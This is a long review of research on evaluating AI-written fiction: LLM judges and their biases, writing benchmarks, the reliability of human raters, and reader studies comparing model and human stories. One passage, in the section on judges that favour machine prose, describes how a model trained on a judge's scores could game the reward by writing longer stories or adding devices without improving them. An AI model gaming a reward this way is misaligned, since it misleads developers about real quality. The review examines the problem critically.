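A novel may contain hundreds of metaphors, and each can be good without the whole set forming a pattern. Suppose the piano tuner's story is about what people owe to relatives they never knew. The novelist might draw several metaphors from debt. Early on, the uncle's house feels as if it is on loan to Ines. In the quarrel over the fence, the neighbour keeps accounts of every slight. Later, the river coming up the lane is described as a bailiff. By the time Ines finds the deed, which is a real property document, readers have had debt in mind for a hundred pages without anyone mentioning the theme.

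These images don't all have to be the best ones for their scenes. "Keeps accounts" is close to a cliché, and a writer looking only for novelty and aptness might compare the neighbour to a terrier. The phrase is worth using because it connects to the bailiff who comes later. The novelist also has to leave debts out of most scenes, or readers will see the pattern too soon and tire of it.

Scores for single metaphors can't detect these patterns. If someone swapped metaphors between ten novels and each one was just as fresh and apt in its new scene, the average scores would stay the same but the patterns would disappear. A count of repeated phrases could be even more misleading, because it might class the debts as a verbal tic.

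Researchers could build a better measure from the formula for shared names. They could label every metaphor by its source, such as debt or weather, and calculate the chance that two metaphors from the same book share a source. They could then do the same for pairs from different books by the same writer or model. A pattern made for one book would raise the first probability much more than the second, while a habitual image like the lighthouse would raise both. Readers would still have to judge whether the image develops or only repeats.

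A model that writes a book over many calls also needs a record of the images it has used. NstAgent's narrative state tracked Kaelen's singing stone, which mattered to the plot, but had no place to record a comparison between a river and a bailiff. A model with the whole book in its context window has every earlier image available, but still has to choose the few worth repeating. Adding a list of images to the outline would be easy, though getting the model to use them sparingly may be harder, since GPT-4.1 put a simile in all 100 of its Persian sentences when asked only for a literary text.

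## Scoring literary quality by machine

Most researchers cannot afford to pay people to read thousands of long stories, so they often have a language model score the stories instead. The quality scores for NstAgent and Magnet came from LLM judges. These judges can be good at ranking models whose abilities differ widely. They are much worse at predicting which of two competent stories people will prefer, and that comparison matters more as models improve.

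### How a judge produces a score

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) uses a typical method:

1. The prompt contains a story and defines one quality. For surprise, it asks whether the story takes an unexpected turn or has a plot twist.
2. The prompt explains the scale, from 1 (no evidence of the quality) to 5 (clear, strong evidence).
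3. The judge returns a score, a justification of up to 30 words and a short quotation from the story.
4. A program repeats this for 11 qualities and runs the whole process three times.
5. The researchers compare the results with scores from human readers.

A judge can also read two stories and pick the better one. Researchers usually run each pair in both orders, because many judges are biased towards the first story or towards the second.

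If a judge scores several qualities, someone has to decide how to combine the scores. The piano tuner's story might get 9 out of 10 for its language and 3 for its plot. With equal weights it scores 6, but only 4.2 if plot counts for 80 percent. A judge that chooses its own overall score may average the scores for one story and stress a single quality for the next. *HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having a model set the weights for each writing request and a program calculate the overall score.

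The simplest way to check a judge is accuracy, the share of pairs in which it prefers the same story as human readers. Guessing gives 50 percent. For scores, researchers often use a rank correlation, which is 1 if the judge and the readers put the stories in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Kendall's version counts pairs of stories:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_j)(C+D+T_h)}}$$

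$C$ is the number of pairs that the judge and the readers put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $T_j$ is the number of pairs that only the judge scores equally, and $T_h$ is the number that only the readers score equally. Four stories make six pairs. If the judge swaps the middle two stories in the readers' ranking, $C$ is 5, $D$ is 1 and the correlation is 0.67. Spearman's correlation, which compares positions in the two rankings, is 0.8 for the same example, so values of the two correlations can't be compared directly.

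A judge can rank models correctly even if it is often wrong about single texts, because each model's score averages over many texts. Feng and colleagues, for example, report a correlation of 0.93 with human judgments for rankings of ten models. *The Progress Illusion* (2025) warns that a high overall correlation can also hide a weakness. It found that judges relying on a single reference text ranked models well only within certain ranges of ability.

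### What the main benchmarks ask

Most writing benchmarks measure how well models write, but some test the judges that score the writing. WritingBench (2025) and HoWToBench give models a wide range of writing tasks, and *WebNovelBench* (Lin, Zheng and Wang, 2026) compares models with published novelists. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judges can predict readers' votes.

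| Benchmark | Material | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 1,239 writing requests in Chinese and English | Criteria that a model draws up for each request |
| HoWToBench | 1,302 writing requests in Chinese | Weighted scores for content, format and overall impression |
| WebNovelBench | Synopses from 100 Chinese web novels | Eight qualities, converted to a rank among 4,000 novels |
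| LitBench | 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit | How often the judge picks the story with more votes |

WritingBench and HoWToBench both include practical documents, so a high rank on either only partly reflects skill at fiction. HoWToBench asks models to fill gaps in a text, expand an outline or write from a one-sentence summary. GPT models did well at filling gaps but much worse when they had little to work from. For 137 of the 1,302 texts, Feng and colleagues used a model's version as the reference because their experts preferred it to the human original, although they describe their reference texts as expert-written and free of AI content.

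For WebNovelBench, a model summarized the characters, plot points and important scenes of ten chapters from each novel. The models under test then wrote chapters from these synopses. DeepSeek-V3 scored these chapters from 1 to 5 for literary devices, sensory detail, balance between characters, distinctive dialogue, consistent characters, atmosphere, fit with the setting and links between scenes. A program combined the eight scores with nearly equal weights and calculated the share of human novels that scored no higher than the model's writing.

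Qwen3-235B scored 99.9 percent, DeepSeek-R1 99.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99.0, while GPT-4o scored 69.1 and Llama 3.3 only 9.0. Lin and colleagues conclude that the leading models match top web novels. The scale captures something about quality, since 25 novels connected with the Mao Dun Literature Prize, a major Chinese award, also scored high.

But the test probably overrates the models. Their prompts included the eight criteria, which the novelists never saw. The judge also gives higher scores for more literary devices and more frequent sensory description, and other studies have found that some models use a lot of both. The benchmark caps each response at 4,096 tokens, so it tests chapters rather than whole novels. EQ-Bench's long-form test asks for eight chapters per story, but it has only 12 stories.

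All 24 models on WebNovelBench date from 2025 or earlier, and those on HoWToBench are about as old, so neither ranking shows where the best models of late 2026 stand. WebNovelBench also has little room to distinguish stronger models, because ten of the 24 already rank above 96 percent of the novels.

### Choosing the better of two stories

Fein and colleagues built LitBench from pairs of stories, averaging 550 words each, that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt. They kept a pair only if both stories had at least ten votes, one had clearly more votes than the other, and the winner was the newer story, which had had less time to collect votes. The winner was longer in 65 percent of the remaining pairs, so the team removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

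Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the winner 73 percent of the time, the best result for a model without special training. GPT-4.1 managed 70 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 58 percent. Small models that the team trained on 43,827 similar pairs reached 78 percent. One training method gives every story a score $r$ and calculates the probability that readers prefer story A to story B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

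One method gives each text a score and uses the gap between two scores to estimate the chance that the higher-scoring text wins a comparison. A lead of 1 point means a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 2 points means 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the actual winners as likely as possible. The other method shows the model both texts and trains it to answer "A" or "B" for the better one. When Fein and colleagues trained models to write out their reasoning before answering, accuracy fell to 72 percent.

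The judges did much worse on stories by other models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and a trained judge picked the best and worst of each 64. Readers preferred the story it ranked best 57 percent of the time and the one it ranked worst 41 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance as a judge. The judges may have ranked the stories poorly, or stories by the same model may hardly differ in quality. Either way, a judge that does well on human writing may be little help in choosing between a model's drafts.

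More recent judges have similar problems. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested eight judges on creative texts in Chinese and English that averaged about 3,500 tokens. They also recorded how often a judge's verdict changed when the two texts being compared swapped positions.

| Judge | Accuracy | Contradicted itself | Accuracy on the other pairs |
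|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. When a judge picks the text in the same position in both orders, it is right once and wrong once, so those pairs score exactly 50 percent and can be removed. Kimi K2.6 gave the most consistent answers across the two orders, but they were often wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted itself on most pairs but was right on about 72 percent of the rest, which were probably easier. A researcher could still run it in both orders, discard the contradictory answers and get fairly good results on the few pairs that remain.

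The judges' accuracy on creative writing did not fall for longer texts, so length was not the main problem. Detailed criteria didn't help much either, raising GPT-5.2's accuracy to 57.2 percent but leaving the other judges about the same or slightly worse. *RAVEL* (2026), by contrast, found that its judge, when given a rubric, agreed with people on 92 percent of pairs of complete texts, compared with 72 percent without one. A good reference text made an even bigger difference. But a reference is most useful when there is something close to a right answer, as when a model fills a gap in an existing text, and a request for an original story has no such answer.

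### Scores at the top of the scale

Judges that give numerical scores have a different problem. Once they give a story the top score, they can't score a better one any higher. Tutone and colleagues compared 100 human stories from Reddit with 100 by five models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. The model stories were 200 to 500 words long. The team collected 441 ratings from 115 people and used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, without telling the people or Llama who had written the stories. The table gives average scores out of 5.

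| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, model stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

Readers saw no reliable difference between the two groups on any of these 11 qualities. The judge rated the model stories higher on all of them. It gave every model story full marks for creativity, originality and four other qualities, so those scores couldn't distinguish the better model stories from the weaker ones.

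The judge's scores for the human stories varied more but still correlated weakly, at best, with the readers' scores. The rank correlation was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. If there were no ties, 0.23 would mean that the judge and the readers put about 62 percent of story pairs in the same order. The highest correlation was 0.31, for elaboration, which depends partly on how much detail a story contains. The study used one open model from 2024 as the judge, so a stronger model might do better.

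Mathematical measures were no better. The Creativity Index, which checks how much of a text's wording already appears on the web, had a correlation of only 0.07 with the readers' creativity scores.

One score can also influence the next. In preliminary tests, Tutone and colleagues asked for all 11 scores in one call and found that they rose and fell together. A fluent story full of borrowed ideas could therefore get credit for originality too, a bias psychologists call the halo effect. The team gives no figures for the problem, but it was serious enough that they switched to a separate call for each quality. Separate calls shouldn't remove the correlation entirely, since the readers' creativity scores also correlated with all ten of their other scores.

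Scores for long fiction can also cluster near the top of the scale. Wan and Chen's judge gave nearly all their stories about 9 out of 10 for writing quality, even where stories written with NstAgent had far fewer contradictions than those written with rolling summaries. Both results could be correct, but if these stories score 9, a much better book could not score much higher.

### Emotion, metaphor and plot holes

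How well a judge performs depends on what it has to detect. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, compared seven judges, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with five human raters on 100 short literary texts in Persian written by people and 100 written by GPT-3.5. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the judges' scores and the raters' scores.

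| Quality | Human texts | Model texts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Overall creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Fluency (variety of ideas) | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The judges were weakest on emotion and attractiveness, which probably matter most to whether someone enjoys a text. Giving the judges examples, combining their votes or having them debate did not consistently help. For originality, fluency and elaboration, simple word-based formulas matched the human scores about as well as the best judge did. Formulas did poorly on stories, but the two results are compatible because most of the Persian texts are only about a sentence long and have no plot to assess.

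In the earlier Persian study by Tourajmehr and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet confused similes with metaphors. Two people labelling the same devices agreed 80 to 84 percent of the time. A judge that mislabels a simile or metaphor could still recognize a good image. The confusion matters more when a benchmark asks the judge to assess literary devices directly, as WebNovelBench does, although WebNovelBench used a different judge and language.

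Plot holes are a better test of whether a judge has followed the story. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) create them by reversing a fact. Suppose the opening of the piano tuner's story establishes that Ines never met her uncle. A model rewrites the story as if she had spent every summer with him, and a program joins the original opening to the rewritten middle and end. Human checkers accepted about 70 percent of the resulting errors. The final test has 207 flawed stories and 207 originals, averaging 731 words.

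Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly said whether a story had a plot hole 76 percent of the time, the same accuracy as nine undergraduates studying English. GPT-4o scored 64 percent, and guessing would give 50. On a second set of stories, which averaged about 2,700 words, o1 did best, with 61 percent. A separate measure scored whether a model could point to the contradictory sentences. On this measure, o1 scored 0.53 for the longer stories, hardly better than the 0.51 for a program that always answers that there is no error.

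Students mostly overlooked details, while the models wrongly flagged characters' bluffs or magic in a fairy tale as errors. More reasoning rarely helped, because a model whose first judgment was wrong tended to keep it.

False alarms also make it harder to use a judge of this kind on new fiction. The team's best system reported plot holes in 14 percent of the original stories, compared with 27 to 53 percent of modern retellings by various models. Some of the difference reflects real errors, such as when a horse from the fairy tale still talks to its owner in the modern version and nobody is surprised. But the system flagged so many of the originals that its percentages are not a reliable count of actual errors.

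These results are from early 2025. Newer judges are clearly better at finding explicit contradictions, such as those Wan and Chen planted in much longer stories, but a plot hole is often harder to find because the reader may have to work out that two events can't both have happened. Sclar and colleagues' test would be worth repeating with the models of late 2026.

### Judges that prefer their own kind of prose

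Tutone and colleagues found that their judge, Llama 3.3, preferred model stories, and they call this a "self-preference bias". But Llama 3.3 hadn't written any of the stories, so they found a preference for machine prose in general. They also cite research from 2024 in which language models could recognize their own output and tended to favour it.

When a judge gives high scores to a model from its own family, it is hard to tell whether the scores reflect bias or good writing. GPT-4o tended to score GPT-3.5's Persian texts above the human ones, which might reflect bias towards its own family, a general preference for model prose or a fair assessment of amateur writing. In WebNovelBench, a DeepSeek judge ranked DeepSeek-R1 second but DeepSeek-V3 well below models from Alibaba, Google and Anthropic. To separate these explanations, researchers could have judges from several families score the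 same stories and compare the results with human ratings. If each judge scored its own family higher than the other judges and the human readers did, that would be good evidence of family bias.

A judge's bias does more damage when its score becomes a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several versions of a story, and training makes versions like the highest-scoring ones more likely. The model may learn to raise its score in ways other than writing better stories. When Fein and colleagues trained a judge without correcting for length, it strongly preferred the longer of two stories. A model trained on this judge's scores would probably learn to write longer stories, whether or not they were better.

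The same could happen with WebNovelBench's criteria, since adding similes and smells may raise a score more easily than improving the plot. If a judge instead gives every draft 5 out of 5, the model learns nothing from comparing their scores.

Training on a judge's scores can still be useful. When Wan and Chen trained a small model this way with reinforcement learning, its stories contained fewer contradictions and scored slightly higher for quality. But a higher score from the judge used in training is weak evidence of better prose. Researchers also need ratings from people, or at least from a judge not used in training.

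### How reliable human ratings are

The case against LLM judges assumes that human ratings are a sound standard, which is often hard to verify. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate longer texts, including 13 about story generation. They looked for 20 details needed to interpret or repeat each evaluation, such as who the raters were and what instructions they received.

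Half of the papers gave seven details or fewer. About a quarter didn't state the number of raters, and the most common number among the rest was three. Only about half included the guidelines. Among papers with more than one rater, only half reported how well the raters agreed. No paper used a statistical calculation to decide how many texts it needed.

The review measured only what the papers disclosed, so poor reporting doesn't prove that the ratings were poor. Its reviewers also had some trouble agreeing. On yes-or-no questions about what a paper reported, they matched the lead authors' answers 81 percent of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreeing on whether a story is moving is much harder than agreeing on these questions of fact.

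Disagreement between readers also limits how well any judge can do. Suppose that $k$ people rate each story and that the correlation between any two raters is $r$. If their disagreements are random, even a perfect judge of quality can't have a higher correlation with their average than

$$\sqrt{\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}}$$

If two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.3, the limit on a machine judge's correlation with their average score is about 0.68. With ten such raters, the limit rises to 0.90. Tutone and colleagues had an average of only 2.2 ratings per story, so noise in the human scores may explain part of their judge's poor results. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even some of the best test sets, with several ratings per item, have too few.

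It is therefore fairer to compare a machine judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. In the earlier Persian study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to the human level of agreement on the human-written texts. In the table, a value of 1 means identical scores.

| Quality | Two people | Claude and their average |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Fluency | 0.42 | 0.39 |
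| Flexibility | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Elaboration | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The comparison slightly favours Claude, because an average of two ratings is less noisy than a single one. The raters were also the study's authors, who had designed the questions. On texts by GPT-3.5, the human raters agreed more with each other than with Claude on all four qualities.

Human evaluation is also not keeping pace with research on longer texts. At EMNLP, a major language-technology conference, Mei and colleagues counted 196 papers on longer texts that used human evaluation in 2023 and 376 in 2025, but the share of longer-text papers using it fell from 55 to 41 percent. Some of these studies use people mainly to check an automated judge, so careless ratings can make a bad judge look good or a good one look bad. Bavaresco (2025) recommends checking a judge against human ratings for each task before using it. For novels,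 that would mean paying people to read novels, since a judge that does well on 500-word Reddit stories may still miss what is wrong with a book.

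## What expert and ordinary readers prefer

Ordinary readers who don't know who wrote a short text now tend to rate a model's writing at least as highly as a person's. In the most detailed study, readers with training in creative writing clearly preferred human prose until the researchers trained a model on the complete works of the author it was imitating. Readers also give a text lower ratings when they think a model wrote it, whoever the real author is, so researchers have to measure the effect of that belief separately from the effect of the text.

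### Six stories and 1,682 readers

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University measured both effects in a study published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. They asked 1,682 adults to read one of six short stories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Humans had written three of the stories, and ChatGPT had written the other three on similar themes. The researchers told each reader that the author was a human or an AI, but this was sometimes false.

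ChatGPT's stories scored 6 percent higher for quality and 8 percent higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), and believing that a human had written them added another 3 percent. Human stories also did better with a human label. Suppose that the label is worth the same 3 percent for every story, and that a human story labelled as AI scores 100 for quality. The four combinations would then score roughly as follows:

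| Real author | Labelled as AI | Labelled as human |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 103 |
| ChatGPT | 106 | 109 |

The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that readers gave their highest ratings to ChatGPT's stories when they believed a human had written them, which matches the best combination in the table. If the 3 percent figure is right, the text affected ratings more than the label did, and ChatGPT's stories would be rated higher than the human ones even if both were labeled correctly.

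About 280 readers rated each story, so the average ratings are precise. But the study compares only three ChatGPT stories with three human ones, which may have been weaker than usual. If neither side were better in general, ChatGPT would still win on all three themes one time in eight. The study shows that ChatGPT can write a short story that ordinary readers prefer to a person's story on a similar theme, but not how often this happens.

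In two further experiments, 905 people each read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to pick the human one. They were right 39 percent of the time in one experiment and 52 percent in the other; guessing would give 50 percent. An earlier version of the paper, *Bot or not*, correctly describes these readers as "no better than chance", but 39 percent is too low to be luck if about half of the 905 took part in each experiment. Readers in that experiment probably noticed a difference between the stories but drew the wrong conclusion about who wrote which.

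Holloway's *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* reports that people who said they knew a lot about AI were better at picking out the human story, but those who said they knew a lot about literature were not.

### Results with other stories

Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025), in *I, ChatGPT*, used far more stories and got a less favourable result for the model. They gave 100 German students 50 minutes each to write the most entertaining story they could, in up to 400 words, on a subject such as a creative saleswoman. GPT-3.5 wrote stories from the same 100 prompts in September 2023. Each of 380 people then read one of the 200 stories. Readers rated the two kinds equally novel and entertaining, but they were less absorbed in GPT-3.5's stories.

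The Villanova readers, by contrast, found ChatGPT's stories more absorbing. The German study tested an old model against students writing under time pressure, so neither result overrides the other. But the German study has the advantage of using more stories, 100 on each side, so one unusually good or bad story could hardly have changed its result.

Appel and colleagues attribute the difference to personal pronouns, which GPT-3.5 used less often. Words such as "I" and "she" help readers follow events from one character's point of view. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, since nobody changed the pronouns in a story to test the effect. The lack of pronouns could also be a by-product of another difference, such as summarizing events that a person would have written as a scene.

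In a similar test, the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence put eight stories of about 350 words on his blog and asked readers to rate them and guess which were by AI. Four were by Lawrence and three other established authors, and four were by ChatGPT 5, according to AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers couldn't reliably tell them apart and preferred the AI stories. The readers chose to take part, so they may not be typical, and a 350-word story leaves out much of what a novelist is good at. Still, the writers were experienced, and many readers of a fantasy novelist's blog presumably know the genre.

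### The penalty for an AI label

Believing that AI wrote a story affects readers' ratings more consistently than the text itself does. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes a study in which stories by the latest version of ChatGPT at the time were nearly as good as human ones. Readers rated a story poorly when they believed that AI had written it, even if a person had.

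*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports the largest set of experiments on this question. It covers 16 experiments with 27,491 people, according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. In the first five, people read poems and short stories by ChatGPT and rated how good, creative and enjoyable they were. Ratings fell when readers thought a model had written a text or helped write it. This penalty persisted across different kinds of writing and despite several methods that earlier research had suggested for reducing it.

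According to the paper, readers rated the supposedly AI-written texts lower because they considered them less authentic. This is plausible for a story about grief, for example, where a reader may care whether the writer has ever lost anyone. A low rating for a text labelled as AI-written is therefore poor evidence of weak prose.

*Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) found that language models also prefer text labeled as human-written. Without labels, however, the LLM judge in the study by Tutone and colleagues preferred the models' stories. LLM judges therefore seem to resemble the Villanova readers, in that they favor the models' prose but less so when it is labeled as AI-written.

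A lower rating doesn't necessarily make people stop reading. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) showed 654 people a short story labelled as either human-written or AI-generated, then asked them to judge it and to say how much money they would pay, and how much work they would do, to finish it. Johnson (2025) reports in *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* that people preferred the story when it had the human label, but most would spend as much time and money on it under either label. Ratings may partly express what people think of AI in general, while the choice to read on depends more on wanting to know what happens next.

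### Experts and ordinary readers judge the same passages

None of these studies compares trained readers with untrained ones on the same texts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) made that comparison in a preregistered study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They wanted to know whether more training would let models match professionally trained writers at literary fiction, since earlier research had found that prompting alone could not.

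The experts were 28 writers from leading American programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual advanced degree in creative writing. For each task, they wrote a passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. They received 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the new passage. They earned $75 per passage and had no time limit.

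GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024, received the same prompts. For a second comparison, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means that they trained it further on chosen texts:

1. They bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words.
2. GPT-4o described in detail what happens in each passage.
3. They trained a separate version of GPT-4o for each author to turn these descriptions back into the author's own words.
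4. Each version then wrote one new passage from a description. The original of that passage was not in its training material.

The 28 experts and 516 college-educated readers from the recruitment site Prolific judged pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. To judge quality, they chose the better-written passage. To judge style, they also saw the real author's passage and chose the one that matched it more closely. No expert judged a pair that included their own work.

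Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the model's passage with the odds of choosing the person's. If $p$ is the probability that a reader chooses the model's passage, then

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

A value above 1 favours the model. Because of the square, these ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than they were. An odds ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose the model 74 percent of the time, about 2.9 times as often as they chose the person. The table gives both the odds ratios and the percentages. The percentages for prompted models come from the formula.

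| Readers and question | Prompted models: odds ratio | Chose the model | Fine-tuned GPT-4o: odds ratio | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Ordinary readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Ordinary readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

When the models were only prompted, experts judged the human writer's work better in nearly three quarters of the comparisons, while ordinary readers slightly preferred the models' writing. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the models' writing. The experts' preference was fairly narrow on quality, with a plausible range of 52 to 63 percent, but clear on style.

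Ordinary readers hardly agreed with each other on the quality of the prompted passages, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts. The 57 percent is therefore an average over very mixed opinions, and many passages had no clear winner among these readers.

Results from two AI detectors also differed between the prompted and fine-tuned passages. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages and 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones, and it didn't misclassify any human-written passages. GPTZero flagged 91 percent of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones.

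Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words of raw text would cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The MFA writers would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The comparison leaves out turning short passages into a publishable novel, which could easily be most of the work.

Newspaper readers showed a similar but weaker preference. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a blind quiz in *The New York Times* in which more than 86,000 people compared human and AI passages, and 54 percent preferred the AI ones.

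### Why fine-tuning changed the experts' verdict

Experts tended to reject the passages from prompted models that the detector Pangram rated most likely to be machine-written. Ordinary readers didn't penalize passages for these signs of machine writing. After fine-tuning, hardly any passages still had them, and the experts' penalty mostly disappeared.

The frequency of clichés, one of the signs, accounted for 16.4 percent of the link between Pangram's score and the experts' choices in the prompted passages. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3 percent, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning removes the habits that make a model's writing recognizable rather than merely hiding them.

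Clichés explain only part of the link, though. Together, the three stylistic features they examined accounted for about a quarter of it, so most of what the experts disliked remains unidentified. It might include the descriptions of tight chests and the explained themes that Russell and colleagues found in the models' stories. GPT-4o could stop producing whatever the experts disliked after more training, which bears on why default model prose is so uniform.

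The format of the test also favoured the fine-tuned models. They were fine-tuned solely to turn descriptions into passages by one author, which is what the test required. They had learned from everything the author had published, while the human writers had 20 samples to imitate. This advantage matters more for style than for quality, since readers judged quality without seeing the author's own passage, but the human writers were still imitating someone else's style. The study doesn't show that a fine-tuned model writes better than Atwood, or better than an MFA writer working in their own style.

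When the team combined the judgments of both groups of readers, the fine-tuned model won most comparisons on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, and its lead was statistically significant for 21 of them. Authors with long careers supplied much more training text, but this made no noticeable difference. However, each fine-tuned model wrote only one passage, so the comparison depends on 30 machine-written passages and can't show whether a model would keep producing good ones.

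### Why the two groups may differ

Model prose may appeal to ordinary readers because it is easy to follow. Weisberg suggested that the AI stories in the Villanova study were clearer and more direct than the human ones and usually "stated their themes explicitly", according to a press report quoted in a forum discussion with naught101. StoryScope found the same tendency in the models' stories. People who read one story for a paid survey have little reason to puzzle over it, so a story with an explicit theme has an advantage. MFA workshops teach people to see that explicitness as a fault.

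Il Foglio quotes Cameron Jones, a psychologist at Stony Brook University who was not involved in the Villanova study, as saying that models learn to be an "average, inoffensive and accommodating individual". Such a writer would do well in a survey of general readers because few people would strongly dislike the result. A more distinctive writer might be the favourite of some readers and get low scores from the rest. A story that everyone finds fairly good can therefore get the same average rating as one that a third of readers love.

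Experience with model prose may matter as much as literary training. In the Villanova study, only familiarity with AI helped people identify the human story; a reported interest in fiction did not. This need not conflict with the MFA experts' dislike of machine-sounding passages, because an expert can dislike a cliché without suspecting that a machine wrote it, and reporting an interest in fiction is a much lower standard than admission to an MFA programme.

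The experts also made more comparisons during the experiment, about 51 each on average, against 18 for each ordinary reader. A phrase that seems fresh in the first passage may be tiresome by the twentieth, so the experts may have judged the prompted models more harshly partly because they had read more of their output. Showing both groups the same number of passages, and checking whether their preferences change along the way, would help to separate the effect of expertise from that of repeated exposure.

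Most studies hide this kind of repetition. In the Villanova study, for example, each reader saw only one story. With the simple prompts that Hamilton and Mimno tested, about half of the models' stories contained a lighthouse, so someone who read five at random would have a more than 80 percent chance of finding a lighthouse in at least two.

Something similar happens when people write with a model's help. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers found these writers' stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative, but the stories also resembled each other more. The metaphors Dong and Yakura studied followed the same pattern. A preference for one model story over one human story is therefore weak evidence that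 readers would prefer a collection of model stories to a collection of human ones.

### From short passages to whole books

A 450-word passage is half a percent of a 90,000-word novel. Chakrabarty and colleagues defend the length by arguing that a short passage isolates the voice and quality that a writer has to sustain in a longer work. The passages are a reasonable test of prose, but the prompts specified what should happen, so neither the people nor the models had to invent a plot. A passage this short also gives a model little opportunity to contradict itself, drop a subplot or use the same image in every chapter.

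In *How Creative is AI writing?*, Asano and Bastos studied Japanese fiction written by AI alone and by people working with AI. They had 58 people with backgrounds in creative writing rank the endings of 25 stories. An ending has to make use of what came before, so ranking endings tests more than prose and comes closer to the problems of long fiction than judging a free-standing passage does, without requiring people to read a novel.

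Sales provide some evidence of what readers prefer in whole books. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran AI detection on the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels and other genre fiction sold on Amazon and published between January 2023 and March 2026. None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text, so buyers had no label to guide them, although some may have had suspicions.

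| Detected AI text | Share of books | Share of early sales | Share of the top 5% by early sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 73% |
| More than a quarter of the book | 20.0% | 12.1% | 10% |

On average, a book with substantial AI text sold about half as many copies around its release as a book with none. But some sold very well, including one that sold 80,431 copies. The share of all sales that went to books with substantial AI text rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Part of that rise reflects the growing number of such books, so it doesn't show that each one became more popular.

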